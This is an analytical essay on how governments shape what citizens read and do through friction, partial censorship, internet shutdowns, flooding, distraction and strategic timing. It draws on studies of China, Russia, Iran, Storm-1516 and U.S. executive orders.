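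Without news, a supporter with θ = 0.3 and an opponent with θ = 0.8 both expect compliance to be worth 0.5, so the supporter complies and the opponent refuses. With news, both comply if the regime turns out to be good and refuse if it turns out to be bad. The ruler therefore loses the supporter's compliance half the time and gains the opponent's compliance half the time, so he would prefer that only his opponents read the news.

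News can make a regime look better without praising it. Heo and Zerbini give the example of honest American reporting on drug deaths or gun violence in the United States, which may improve a Chinese reader's opinion of her own government. State television could report the same things, but an opponent of the government would not believe it.

For only opponents to read the news, they must be willing to overcome a higher barrier than supporters are. The value of the news alone does not ensure this. For a supporter it is 0.5θ, because half the time she learns that the regime is bad and gets θ by refusing instead of nothing by complying. For an opponent it is 0.5(1 − θ), because half the time she learns that the regime is good and gets 1 by complying instead of θ by refusing. Both values are highest near θ = 0.5, so undecided people want the news most. Heo and Zerbini therefore add a second benefit,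 the enjoyment of things such as foreign films and social media, and assume that people enjoy these more the more they dislike the regime. In the example, this enjoyment is worth 0.51θ.

A supporter's total benefit is then 1.01θ, which is at most 0.505. An opponent's is 0.5 + 0.01θ, which is more than 0.505 and at most 0.51. If the ruler sets the barrier at 0.505, every opponent gets past it and no supporter does. The results below assume that citizens' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

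| Cost of access | Who reads the foreign newspaper | Compliance if the regime is good | Compliance if it is bad | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.505 | All opponents (θ above 0.5) | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5075 | Strong opponents (θ above 0.75) | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.51 or more | Nobody | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A cost of 0.505 gives the ruler as much compliance as full censorship when the news is bad, and twice as much when it is good. But he has very little room for error, because raising the cost by 1 percent would stop everyone from paying it and erase the gain. Setting it slightly too low does much less harm, since average compliance is still almost 75 percent at 0.5. The room for error would be larger if opponents enjoyed foreign content much more than supporters did.

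The strategy fails if opponents and supporters enjoy foreign content equally. For example, if nobody enjoys it at all and the cost of access is 0.2, only people with θ between 0.4 and 0.6 get the news. The ruler loses half the compliance of the supporters in that group and gains half the compliance of the opponents, so total compliance is again 50 percent. In the fuller model, state media has already won over many doubters, so more of the waverers are on the ruler's side and partial access loses him more compliance than it gains. He does best to raise the cost until nobody seeks out the news.

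The Instagram users who installed VPNs mostly wanted to see their friends' photographs, and there is little sign that they disliked the government more than the users who gave up on the app. A barrier that selects people by how much they want Instagram won't keep the government's supporters away from foreign news. The effect on opponents is also doubtful. Heo and Zerbini cite an experiment in Rwanda in which VPN access lowered support for the regime among its supporters and had no effect on its opponents. The drop among supporters gives a ruler reason to keep them away from foreign news. But the ruler's gain in the model comes entirely from opponents whom foreign news persuades to comply, and the Rwandan experiment found no sign of such opponents.

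Heo and Zerbini also leave out collective action. In their model, each citizen decides alone, and the ruler adds up the results. In the bad-news case, half the population has learned from the same newspapers that the regime is bad, but the ruler loses nothing because those people would have refused anyway. In a real country, they might find one another on the same foreign sites and organise, and refusing together in public would be a bigger problem for the ruler than refusing separately at home.

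Governments may have simpler reasons to leave gaps. Exporters and foreign companies need the open internet, and technical limits may make a complete block too expensive. Heo and Zerbini argue that such constraints can't be the whole explanation in China and Iran. They say that if those governments wanted to keep everyone off foreign sites and could make access at least moderately difficult, the strongest opponents would stay behind the wall, because news that couldn't change their minds would be of little use to them. Surveys suggest that strong opponents do get past it, but they may do so only because they enjoy foreign sites. The surveys don't show that anyone set the level of difficulty with them in mind.

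### "Informational autocracy" and the evidence against it

Heo and Zerbini offer their model as one explanation of how "informational autocracies" work. The term comes from the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argued in 2019 that dictatorships based on mass terror have largely given way to ones based on manipulating information. Such a ruler stays in power by convincing most people that he is competent. A small informed elite knows he is not, so he buys off or censors its members. Guriev and Treisman supported this with evidence that recent autocrats use less political violence, try to conceal the punishments they do impose, imitate democratic institutions, and give speeches that focus more on their performance than on threats.

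Guriev and Treisman's claim is broader than Roberts's. A ruler can manipulate information through propaganda, bribed editors or invented statistics without making any information harder to reach. They could be right about the decline of terror even if friction contributed little to it.

Their evidence on violence will also undercount political punishments if rulers conceal them. Roberts gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei, whom the Chinese authorities arrested in 2011, officially over taxes. Most observers thought the real reason was a comment he had posted in favour of a Chinese "Jasmine revolution". A dataset that records the official charge would count him as a tax case. Killings are harder to disguise than motives, so the decline in mass killing is probably real, but the number of people in prison for what they have written is much less certain.

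Counting prisoners can also understate the effect of a threat. Under a Chinese law that Roberts describes, someone who posts an online "rumour" can go to jail for up to three years if enough people view or share it. Police in Gansu province detained a middle-school pupil who had accused them of complicity in a death at a karaoke bar. One widely reported case like this may silence many people who won't appear in any dataset.

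Russia's and Iran's actions in the past few years are the strongest evidence that modern regimes have not given up cruder methods. Guriev and Treisman had used Vladimir Putin's Russia as a leading example of the new kind of autocracy.

### Russia moves from slowing to blocking

Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter in March 2021, after the company failed to delete posts the regulator objected to. It blocked the site a year later, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Similarly, it blocked YouTube 19 months after first slowing it.

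Throttling may have prepared users for a ban. Someone who has put up with a stuttering YouTube for a year and a half may have already moved to a Russian video site, and won't rush to install a VPN when YouTube disappears. Or throttling may have failed because too many people put up with it or got round it, so the authorities resorted to a ban. Both explanations could be true, for different users. The Twitter block looks more like a response to a war than the end of a gradual plan. *Wielki rosyjski firewall* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, is pessimistic about where this leads, and its subtitle describes an attempt by the Kremlin at a final reckoning with the free internet.

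The Russian authorities have also restricted the messaging services WhatsApp and Telegram. By June 2026 WhatsApp's audience in Russia had fallen by 43 percent and Telegram's by 49 percent (Antipov 2026, *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*). Instagram lost a similar share in China, 47 percent, but the measures differ and the resemblance may be a coincidence. Messengers should be hard to give up, because a user who leaves loses touch with everyone who stays, but they also quickly lose their value once enough of a user's friends have left.

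In October 2026 WhatsApp's audience on Android phones in Russia grew for the first time since the blocks began, and Telegram's grew too, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026), which used figures from the analytics company Digital Budget. This may be the start of a recovery. If people were learning to use VPNs, it would be an example of the gateway effect, but audience figures alone can't show how people connected or what else they read.

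CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026) found that advertisers were also still increasing their spending on Telegram in June, even though the competition authority had declared such advertising illegal. The authorities had not yet fined anyone for it. In Hobbs and Roberts's model, this means the penalty (P) was high on paper, but the probability of receiving it (p) was close to zero.

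At the same time, the approved alternative became cheaper. In July the largest mobile operators agreed not to charge for data used by Max, a state-backed messenger, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). The waiver steers people by removing friction from the approved app. Someone with a limited data plan can still use WhatsApp through a VPN, but she pays for the data, while Max uses none of her allowance. The waiver also weakens one of the conditions for a gateway effect, since people with a decent substitute have less reason to look for a way round a block.

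Russia is therefore acting on every part of the calculation at once. Blocking VPN services makes them harder to find and more tiresome to use, fines for deliberately searching for "extremist" material add a risk of punishment, and a free messenger makes the blocked ones less valuable.

### Iran shuts down the network, then sells access to it

A block leaves a connection to the outside world that a VPN can use. A shutdown removes that connection, so almost nobody can get round it without a satellite link. This prevents a gateway effect while the shutdown lasts. But the shutdown also stops online payments, orders and work for everyone who depends on foreign services, including people the government does not want to annoy.

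Iran accepted those drawbacks twice in 2026. When protests spread across the country in January, the authorities imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days. After the United States and Israel began their strikes in late February, they imposed a nationwide blackout of about 88 days. These figures come from the annual survey by the American nonprofit Freedom House, as summarised in VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026). *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Freedom House called the second shutdown the longest nationwide one it had recorded.

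Together the two shutdowns lasted about 108 days, or 30 percent of the twelve months that the survey covered. Iran used lesser restrictions on the other 257 days, but the shutdowns came during mass protests and a war, when the government was in the most danger. A regime may therefore depend on a method to stay in power even if it uses that method for only a few weeks.

By May, Iranian providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages, a form of tiered access in which some customers can buy a better connection than others. Tiers let a government keep banks and exporters online while most people go without, which makes a long shutdown easier to sustain. A government that controls who may buy the better connection can also exclude its opponents, whereas the ruler in Heo and Zerbini's scheme sets one barrier for everyone and hopes his opponents will get past it.

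After the war, users reported that the internet was slower than before and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN, according to *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026). *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), published by a news site hostile to the government, reports that access had also become more expensive by December and that VPN sellers were doing good business. If people close to the authorities share in that business, they have a financial reason to keep the barrier high enough that people need a VPN and low enough that a VPN still works. A barrier maintained for profit in this way would look like porous censorship.

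The government may yet write more of this into law. Lawmakers have received a draft bill to tighten online censorship and limit access, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*, and critics say it resembles one that an earlier outcry forced the authorities to abandon. *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026), published on the website of an exiled opposition group, cites a report in the Tehran newspaper Etemad that a parliamentary committee was reviewing tighter controls in late October. The earlier retreat suggests that visible restrictions are still politically risky in Iran, even after two shutdowns.

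### Ordinary days, crises and organisers

Friction works on people who don't care very much about what is blocked, and in a crisis more people care. When the Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan in January 2020, the number of Twitter users posting from identifiable places in China immediately rose 1.4-fold, and about 320,000 new Chinese users joined because of the crisis. These figures come from a 2022 study by Chang and colleagues, as summarised by Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool. Wanting to know about a dangerous disease was enough to make people who had put up with the block in December look for a VPN in January, even though they had not lost a favourite app.

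A ruler in that position can either let people through or make access so difficult that even worried people give up. China's Instagram block, Russia's Twitter block and Iran's shutdowns all came within days or weeks of the start of mass protests or a war. In such a moment, a ruler may also care less about a ban's long-term drawbacks, such as new VPN users, because successful protests could remove him from office before those drawbacks matter.

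Organisers are a problem for a ruler even when there is no crisis. Someone who has spent months planning a strike won't give up because a page takes five minutes to load. Chinese censors seem to make a similar distinction between critics and organisers. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts compared deleted and surviving posts from nearly 1,400 social media services. Posts that harshly criticised the state and its leaders were no more likely to be deleted than others. The censors targeted posts that might bring people together to act, whether or not those posts criticised anyone. Deletion is still a form of friction for readers, but a government that wants to stop a committed organiser has to threaten or imprison him.

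Fear among a few people also produces some of the friction that everyone else experiences. Roberts points out that when bloggers with many followers censor themselves, readers have a harder time finding anything on the subject, and most never learn why. Threatening a hundred such bloggers can make information scarce for millions of people without frightening them. Intimidating ordinary readers would achieve much less, because each would only stop informing himself, and it would make the government unpopular with all of them.

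This makes it hard to tell how much a regime relies on each method. Suppose ten well-known writers drop a story about a bank failure because a colleague is in jail, and a million people then search for the story and find nothing. A researcher who surveyed the million would find almost no fear. They would say they had looked for a minute or two and given up.

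## How flooding and distraction shift public attention

People can also miss a widely covered story if another topic gets far more coverage. Flooding works this way, and simple arithmetic shows when it should matter.

Suppose a reader sees k posts, drawn at random from n posts about an unwelcome subject and m posts about everything else. The number of posts about the subject that she can expect to see is

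k · n / (n + m).

A censor who deletes posts lowers n. A government that floods leaves n alone and raises m.

In a hypothetical town, residents write 1,000 posts a day on a local forum. On the day after a leak at a chemical plant, 100 of those posts are about the leak, so someone who reads 50 posts at random can expect to see five about it. The town's officials have time to write 3,650 cheerful posts a year. If they publish ten every day, the reader can expect to see 4.95 posts about the leak, a difference too small to notice. If they publish the whole year's posts on the day after the leak, the expected number falls to about 1.1. About a third of such readers would then see nothing about the leak, compared with fewer than one in 200 without the flood.

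She would have to look at more than 230 posts during the burst to find five about the leak. Flooding therefore slows her down, much as friction does, even though every post about the leak still opens instantly.

Real websites don't show posts at random. A site that ranks posts by popularity may bury bland slogans, and a reader who searches for the plant's name will skip most of the flood. The formula fits someone scrolling idly through the newest posts, but it exaggerates the effect on anyone looking for something in particular.

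### The Zhanggong emails

For years, most journalists and academics who wrote about the subject believed that the Chinese government hired people to defend it in online arguments. These people were rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents a post, about $0.08, so they became known as the "50 cent party". Estimates of their number ranged from 250,000 to 2 million, but nobody had a reliable way to tell which posts were theirs.

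In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released an archive of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts analysed 2,341 of these emails in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). People who wrote posts for the government had sent copies to the office to get credit, which gave the researchers 43,757 posts that they knew the government had ordered.

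More than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, wrote 99.3 percent of the posts. King and colleagues found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents, or any other fee, for a post. They also looked for signs of automated posting and concluded that people had written all the posts.

The researchers read a random sample of 200 posts and sorted them by content. Most were what they call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, gratitude to revolutionary martyrs and encouragement to work hard. None argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. The researchers then used a statistical method to estimate how common each category was in the whole collection.

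The office's staff might have reported only their most cheerful work, so King and colleagues also downloaded everything that 498 accounts named in the emails had posted on Weibo, a large Chinese social network. To find similar accounts outside the leak, they selected accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post from the local government's page, first in Zhanggong and then in a random sample of 100 counties. For comparison, they collected posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 cent party.

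| Content (percent of posts) | Users accused of being 50 cent writers | Leaked posts | Weibo accounts named in the leak | Suspected accounts in Zhanggong | Suspected accounts in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerleading | 5 | about 80 | 51 | 57 | 64 |
| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22 | 14 | 23 | 22 | 9 |
| Factual reporting | 8 | very little | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Argument | 36 | almost none | 6 | almost none | 4 |
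| Taunting foreign countries | 29 | almost none | almost none | 4 | 4 |

Chinese internet users had evidently been accusing the wrong people, because they suspected anyone who argued for the government and the real writers rarely argued. Cheerleading was less common on the Weibo accounts than in the leaked posts, so the staff may well have been selective about what they reported, but argument was rare on those accounts too.

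The results from other counties depend on whether the suspected accounts belonged to government writers. To check, King and colleagues posed as ordinary users and sent the account owners private messages. Each message praised a comment and asked whether its writer had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work, or of online commenting. Of the suspected writers who answered, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known writers from the leak and 19 percent of a comparison group who had more than ten followers and no contact with government pages.

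If only half the suspected accounts had belonged to government writers, about 38 percent should have said yes. The actual figure was 59 percent, which suggests that nearly all the accounts belonged to government writers. However, only 6.5 percent of the people contacted replied, and outsiders can't work out the margin of error because the researchers withheld the sample size to protect those involved.

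### Bursts of cheerfulness

The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. describing them as terrorism. By 8:00 it had reported to the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts. Their subjects included local economic development and the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping. Another burst, of 3,500 posts on themes such as good governance, followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi in 2014.

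King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might bring crowds onto the streets. The emails partly support this. They include instructions for writers to "promote unity and stability through positive publicity" and to guide opinion during "emergency events", a term Chinese officials use for protests, among other things.

The largest burst fits the theory less well. More than 18,000 posts, 41 percent of the collection, appeared around Qingming, the spring festival when families tend their relatives' graves, and they praised people who had died for China. King and colleagues point out that Qingming has a history of protest and that officials are told to be vigilant then. But an office that only wanted to mark the holiday would have written the same posts. The bursts after the Shanshan riots and the Urumqi explosion are much harder to explain as routine, but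 together make up only about a tenth of the collection. The researchers accept that some of the posts may be ordinary propaganda work.

### Checking the figure of 448 million

King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government writes about 448 million such posts a year. Many later accounts repeat this number, so it is worth following the calculation:

1. The leak contains 30,215 posts from a single year. It names 202 of the 1,031 low-follower accounts that the researchers found in Zhanggong. If it captured the same fraction of the posts as of the accounts, the district produced 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or 154,216 posts.
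2. At the average rate of internet use in Chinese cities, 62 percent, Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users. That makes 0.531 posts per user.
3. Jiangxi had 22.1 million urban residents, 62 percent of them online, and 23.1 million rural residents, 27.5 percent of them online. This comes to about 20 million internet users, who at 0.531 posts each account for 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing 10.65 million posts by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi gives 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying that by China's 617.58 million internet users gives 448 million.

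The calculation uses two different numbers of internet users for Jiangxi. It multiplies by 20 million to get the province's posts, then divides by 14.68 million to get back to a rate, which raises the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255 for no good reason. If it used the same number both times, the number would cancel out and the rate would stay at 0.531. China's total would then be 0.531 × 617.58 million, or about 328 million posts.

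The comparison with genuine posts contains a second slip. King and colleagues estimate that 52.7 percent of the fabricated posts go to government websites, which leaves 212 million among about 80 billion posts on commercial social media. They describe this as 1 post in 178, but that figure comes from dividing 80 billion by all 448 million fabricated posts, including those on government sites. Dividing by 212 million gives about 1 in 377. With the total corrected to 328 million, the proportion on commercial sites falls to about 1 in 515. None of these corrected figures appears in the paper.

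The assumptions affect the estimate more than either slip. The first step multiplies the leaked posts by five to allow for writers missing from the emails. Without it, the same method gives only about 64 million posts nationwide. The method also assumes that one district, with an unusually rich revolutionary history, represents the whole country. The true number could be from tens of millions to several hundred million, and the researchers say they can't calculate a standard error. The finding that the writers cheered instead of arguing doesn't depend on the total.

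The total is also a poor guide to whether flooding works. The dilution formula implies that one extra post in every 515 would reduce the number of unwelcome posts a casual reader sees by about 0.2 percent, and one in 178 would reduce it by less than 0.6 percent. If the posts distract anyone, it must be because they arrive together or fill particular pages.

Even Zhanggong's large bursts probably didn't swamp everything its residents read. By the paper's figures, Chinese internet users each wrote an average of about 130 posts a year on commercial sites, so Zhanggong's users would have written roughly 100,000 a day. If all 18,000 Qingming posts had appeared on those sites in a single day, they would have made up about 15 percent of that day's posts. But a few hundred posts could fill the comments under one news article, and someone who read only those comments would see little else.

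King and colleagues write that they could not measure how distracting the posts were, and they did not measure what readers noticed or ignored as a result. Their study is strong evidence of what officials published but weaker evidence of why they published it.

### Eleven purchases that never happened

A study of a Russian campaign that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 comes closer to measuring attention. The campaign is an influence operation, meaning an organised and usually concealed effort to shape public discussion. Its operators invent a story and publish it somewhere obscure or on a site that imitates a Western news outlet. They then pay social media influencers to spread it, until real people repeat it without knowing where it came from. Researchers call this "narrative laundering" because it hides a story's origin, as money laundering hides the origin of cash.

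Ukrainian intelligence says that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the campaign's servers and for the AI tools that helped produce its stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Meduza also reports that the campaign was producing stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier. Unlike Zhanggong's office, though, it releases roughly one story a week and depends on other people to talk about it.

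In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied 11 of these stories that appeared between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought something extravagant, such as a yacht, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery.

The invented purchases made the stories easy to track. Before July 2024 hardly anyone had written "Bugatti" in a post about Zelenskyy, and few people could discuss that story without using the word. The share of posts about him that contained it therefore shows how much of the conversation the story took up. Warren and colleagues calculated this share on X, formerly Twitter, for the four weeks before each story's release, the week that began with the release, and the four weeks after, which gave nine observations per story and 99 in total. They then used a regression to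 compare each later week with the same story's level before its release.

In the same way, they also measured how often people searched Google for Zelenskyy together with a story's keywords, relative to all searches for him, and what share of posts on X accused him of corruption or implied it, in any words. For the posts, they had a language model label a random sample of 40,000.

| Measure | Before release | Change in release week | Change one week later | Change two weeks later |
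|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about Zelenskyy with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points | +1.6 points (not significant) |
| Posts suggesting that he is corrupt | 10.2% | +6.8 points | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |

An average story took up about 8 percent of the posts about Zelenskyy on X in its first week. X carried around 75,000 posts a day about him over the whole period, so 8 percent of a typical week's posts would be about 40,000. Linvill told the interviewer Dean Jackson that any marketing company would be proud of such a share (Jackson and Hendrix, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, 2026).

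The corruption measure rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent, which suggests that the stories added to the accusations rather than just replacing older ones. The language model missed 42 percent of the corruption posts that human coders identified in a test sample. But it presumably missed many before the releases as well as after, so its errors are more likely to have understated the rise than created it.

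A more serious doubt is that the campaign's operators may have released stories when Zelenskyy was already in the news, for instance during a debate over military aid. Such a debate would prompt accusations of corruption anyway, but it would not prompt thousands of people to mention a Bugatti. The evidence that the campaign increased mentions of its keywords is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased accusations of corruption.

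Some of the posts may have come from fake accounts. Warren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 20% of users with the fewest followers, and the effects stayed the same or grew. The Google searches also suggest that real people noticed the stories.

### Talk and belief

A story can take up a larger share of discussion without changing anyone's mind. The keyword count includes posts that mocked or corrected a story. Someone who already thought Zelenskyy was corrupt could write ten posts about the Bugatti without changing his opinion, and someone who searched Google for the story may have been checking whether it was true. According to Warren and colleagues, earlier research on foreign influence campaigns looked for changes in political attitudes and voting and found none.

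They offer two reasons why such campaigns might matter anyway. One is that the earlier studies compared people who had seen the original messages with people who had not. If someone in the second group heard the story from a friend, the comparison would miss any effect on her. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it shows only that the studies could have missed an effect.

Politicians may also mistake online discussion for public opinion. Warren and colleagues cite research which found that American legislators were more likely to follow their supporters than to lead them in the topics they discussed on Twitter. They also note that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against funding Ukraine. This example doesn't show that the story changed a vote, and the study didn't measure any political decision.

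Talk of corruption also returned to its old level within a week, so the campaign had to keep supplying new stories. Averaged over all 78 weeks, the 11 releases raised corruption's share of the conversation by about one percentage point. Warren and colleagues suggest that if the campaign's other stories did equally well, it influenced 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. They are extrapolating from 11 stories to at least 65, many of them on subjects other than Zelenskyy's purchases.

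### Waiting for a busy news day

Governments can also release unpopular news when another event has the public's attention. In June 2018, the Russian government announced a higher retirement age and sales tax on the opening day of the football World Cup, which Russia was hosting. In 1994, Silvio Berlusconi's government in Italy issued a decree that freed hundreds of politicians accused or convicted of corruption on the day the national team qualified for the World Cup final. On the afternoon of September 11, 2001, Jo Moore, a British government adviser, wrote to her superiors that it was a good time to release any news they wanted to "bury".

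Moore's memo leaves little doubt about her intention. The other cases could be coincidences, because governments make many unpopular decisions and some will happen to fall on days with other big news. To rule out chance, researchers need a long record of decisions and a measure of what else was in the news.

*Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compared the dates of Israeli military operations against Palestinians with American television news and found that attacks were more likely when predictable events were about to dominate the next day's news. *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) reports that between 2001 and 2011, Israel carried out attacks on 53.2 percent of the days before major American political and sports events, compared with 38.7 percent of other days. The number of victims per day was about 1.5 times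 as high before these events. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

Several details suggest that the timing was deliberate. The pattern held for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and so attract bad publicity, but not for targeted killings, which the army considers too urgent to postpone. The link to the next day's news also fits this explanation. Reports on the day of an attack were just as likely to give the number of victims, but reports a day later were much more likely to show funerals and interview relatives.

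Leaders of democracies seem to time domestic decisions in a similar way. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, studied 1,647 executive orders from 1979 to 2016, which American presidents could sign without Congress's approval. They measured how busy the news was by the total time evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, excluding any about the orders. When the next day's top stories ran five minutes longer, the chance that the president signed an order rose by 2.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 10 percent.

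This timing appeared only when the opposing party controlled Congress. Presidents then have more reason to avoid attention, because their opponents in Congress are likely to criticise an order and television is likely to report the criticism the next day. News coverage of orders was also associated with lower presidential approval only in those periods. In their VoxEU summary, the researchers report that they found no such timing for orders the White House had announced in advance.

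Presidents signed more executive orders around big scheduled events only when their party didn't control Congress. The political calendar could be an innocent explanation, since it affects both events and orders, but it is much the same when the president's party does control Congress, so it probably doesn't account for the pattern. Presidents also didn't sign more orders around earthquakes, terrorist attacks and mass shootings, which fill the news just as well but can't be planned for.

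These two studies give good evidence that governments time their actions to coincide with other big news. The effect on the public is harder to establish. Djourelova and Durante found that other big stories crowd out coverage of executive orders, so a president who signs one on a busy news day probably gets less coverage. But this finding doesn't show whether voters who missed the coverage would have acted on it.

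Publishing many decisions at once could have a similar effect, even without a distracting event like the World Cup. President Donald Trump signed 26 executive orders on the first day of his second term. Gardiner's *Media Coverage (or lack thereof) of Trump's First Week in Office* found that ten leading American news publishers gave some of them much less attention than others. By October 22, 2026, he had issued 292, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order*. That is about 167 a year, almost four times the average in the period that Djourelova and Durante studied. These numbers don't show that he meant to overwhelm anyone, or that readers would have paid more attention to any particular order if he had signed fewer.

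### Changing the subject

Politicians can try to create a distraction instead of waiting for one. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, tested whether Trump did this during his first two years in office to draw attention away from special prosecutor Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election.

The researchers counted how often Trump's tweets mentioned China, jobs and immigration, three of his favourite topics. Each additional headline about Russia or Mueller on ABC's evening news was associated with about 0.2 more mentions that day. The next day's *New York Times* used "Russia" or "Mueller" about 0.4 fewer times for each additional mention.

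The first result is stronger than the second. It held up in nearly all of the statistical models, while the drop in newspaper coverage was only borderline significant and, in one version, indistinguishable from noise. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as that some unmeasured event could explain both results and that they can't tell from their data whether Trump was following a strategy or an instinct.

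The researchers checked their result against coverage of Brexit, which didn't threaten Trump, and found no significant link with his tweets. This gives their result only limited support, because the Brexit estimate was so imprecise that it did not differ significantly from the one for Mueller. A broader check was more convincing. They searched thousands of pairs of words in Trump's tweets for pairs that became more common when a topic was in the news and were followed by less coverage of it. For five harmless topics, including skiing and gardening, only 2 of 7,425 pairs fitted this pattern, a rate about 40 times lower than for Mueller.

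Other leaders behave similarly. The Hertie School's *Social media and social unrest* examined posts by heads of state and government around the world between 2012 and 2016, and found that they posted more during domestic unrest and turned towards foreign policy. The tendency was stronger in democracies, particularly before elections. A democratic leader facing an election can't have protesters' posts deleted, so changing the subject may be one of the few options left. The researchers interpret the shift as an attempt to distract. A president who happened to travel abroad during a strike would produce the same pattern unintentionally, but leaders everywhere are unlikely to travel at such times by chance.

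*Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets* (2018) examined more than 100,000 tweets by Venezuelan legislators during the 2014 protests against President Nicolás Maduro. Opposition legislators concentrated on the protesters and their demands, while the government's supporters tweeted about many different topics. An opposition needs people to focus on one subject for long enough to protest together, so a government under pressure gains when their attention is spread over many.

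China's government can do this on a much larger scale. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe what happened after an earthquake devastated part of Yunnan province in August 2014. Within hours, Chinese media were full of an internet celebrity's confession to gambling and prostitution, and the Chinese Red Cross begged the public to ignore it. They interpret this as a deliberate attempt to draw attention away from the government's poor preparation for the disaster, but they don't estimate how much people would otherwise have read about the earthquake.

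### Who sees the flood?

But much of the flood may reach nobody, or only people who already agree with it. For example, 53 percent of the Zhanggong posts whose location King and colleagues could identify were comments on government websites, which a discontented citizen may never visit. About two-fifths of the Weibo accounts named in the leak had ten followers or fewer and had interacted with the district government's page.

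An account with few followers can still reach many readers, because anyone can comment under a popular account's posts. The posts on government websites are a bigger problem for the theory. When a draft of the study attracted attention in China, the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* published an editorial defending public opinion guidance. Among comments that expressed a view, 82 percent supported the practice on the newspaper's site, compared with 30 percent on Weibo. If local government sites attract a similarly loyal audience, half of the cheerful posts went to people who mostly supported the government already.

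Those posts might still have kept residents who visited a government site to complain from noticing, among so many slogans, how many others had the same complaint. Or the staff may have posted there because it was the easiest way to meet a quota. The emails show workers claiming credit for the posts they had written, and nobody has much reason to care who reads the posts when the reward depends on how many there are.

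Storm-1516 deliberately targets people who already agree with its message. Linvill told Jackson that its influencers bring stories to communities that want to believe them and are likely to share them. The stories are less likely to change opinions, since most of the audience already disliked Zelenskyy. They can still change what people talk about, and enthusiasts produce much of the discussion. However, the study measured posts and searches, so it doesn't show how many separate people took part or how many were new to the subject.

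Distraction has one advantage over persuasion because it can work without changing people's opinions. Supporters and opponents of a government will both miss news of a protest if their feeds are full of something else. Like friction, distraction probably works best on people with only a mild interest, since anyone who cares enough will search for the news.

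## How official procedures can deter people without forbidding anything

Someone who does find the news may want to act on it by voting, joining a protest, suing an official or claiming money the state owes them. Most of these actions involve a procedure, so friction can reduce what people do as well as what they read.

Small losses at each step add up. If nine in ten people complete each step of a six-step procedure, only 53 percent finish. Joint action is even easier to disrupt. Suppose an association needs ten founders, and each must get a certificate from the office in their home district. If each has an 80 percent chance of getting one, independently of the others, all ten succeed only 11 percent of the time. Real founders help each other, so their chance would be higher, but one closed office can still hold up the whole group.

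### Learning, paperwork and stress

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burdens of dealing with an authority into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For example, a woman who wants to complain about a police officer has to find out which office handles complaints and whether hers qualifies, which is a learning cost. Filling in the form and getting a medical report are compliance costs. Telling her story to one of the officer's colleagues is a psychological cost, as are stigma and the feeling of losing control over one's own affairs.

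People weigh these burdens less neatly than the decision rule for reading suggests. Moynihan and colleagues cite research showing that people give too much weight to the present, so an unpleasant hour today can put someone off a benefit worth far more over the following years. A burden may therefore deter even people who have a lot to gain.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Sludge Audits* (2020), uses the related term "sludge" for excessive or unjustified friction. Calling a form sludge therefore implies that it should be shorter or shouldn't exist, while an administrative burden may be reasonable. His earlier article *Sludge and Ordeals* (2018) put the paperwork that the United States government imposed in 2015 at 9.78 billion hours, or about 30 hours per resident, though only part of that was sludge.

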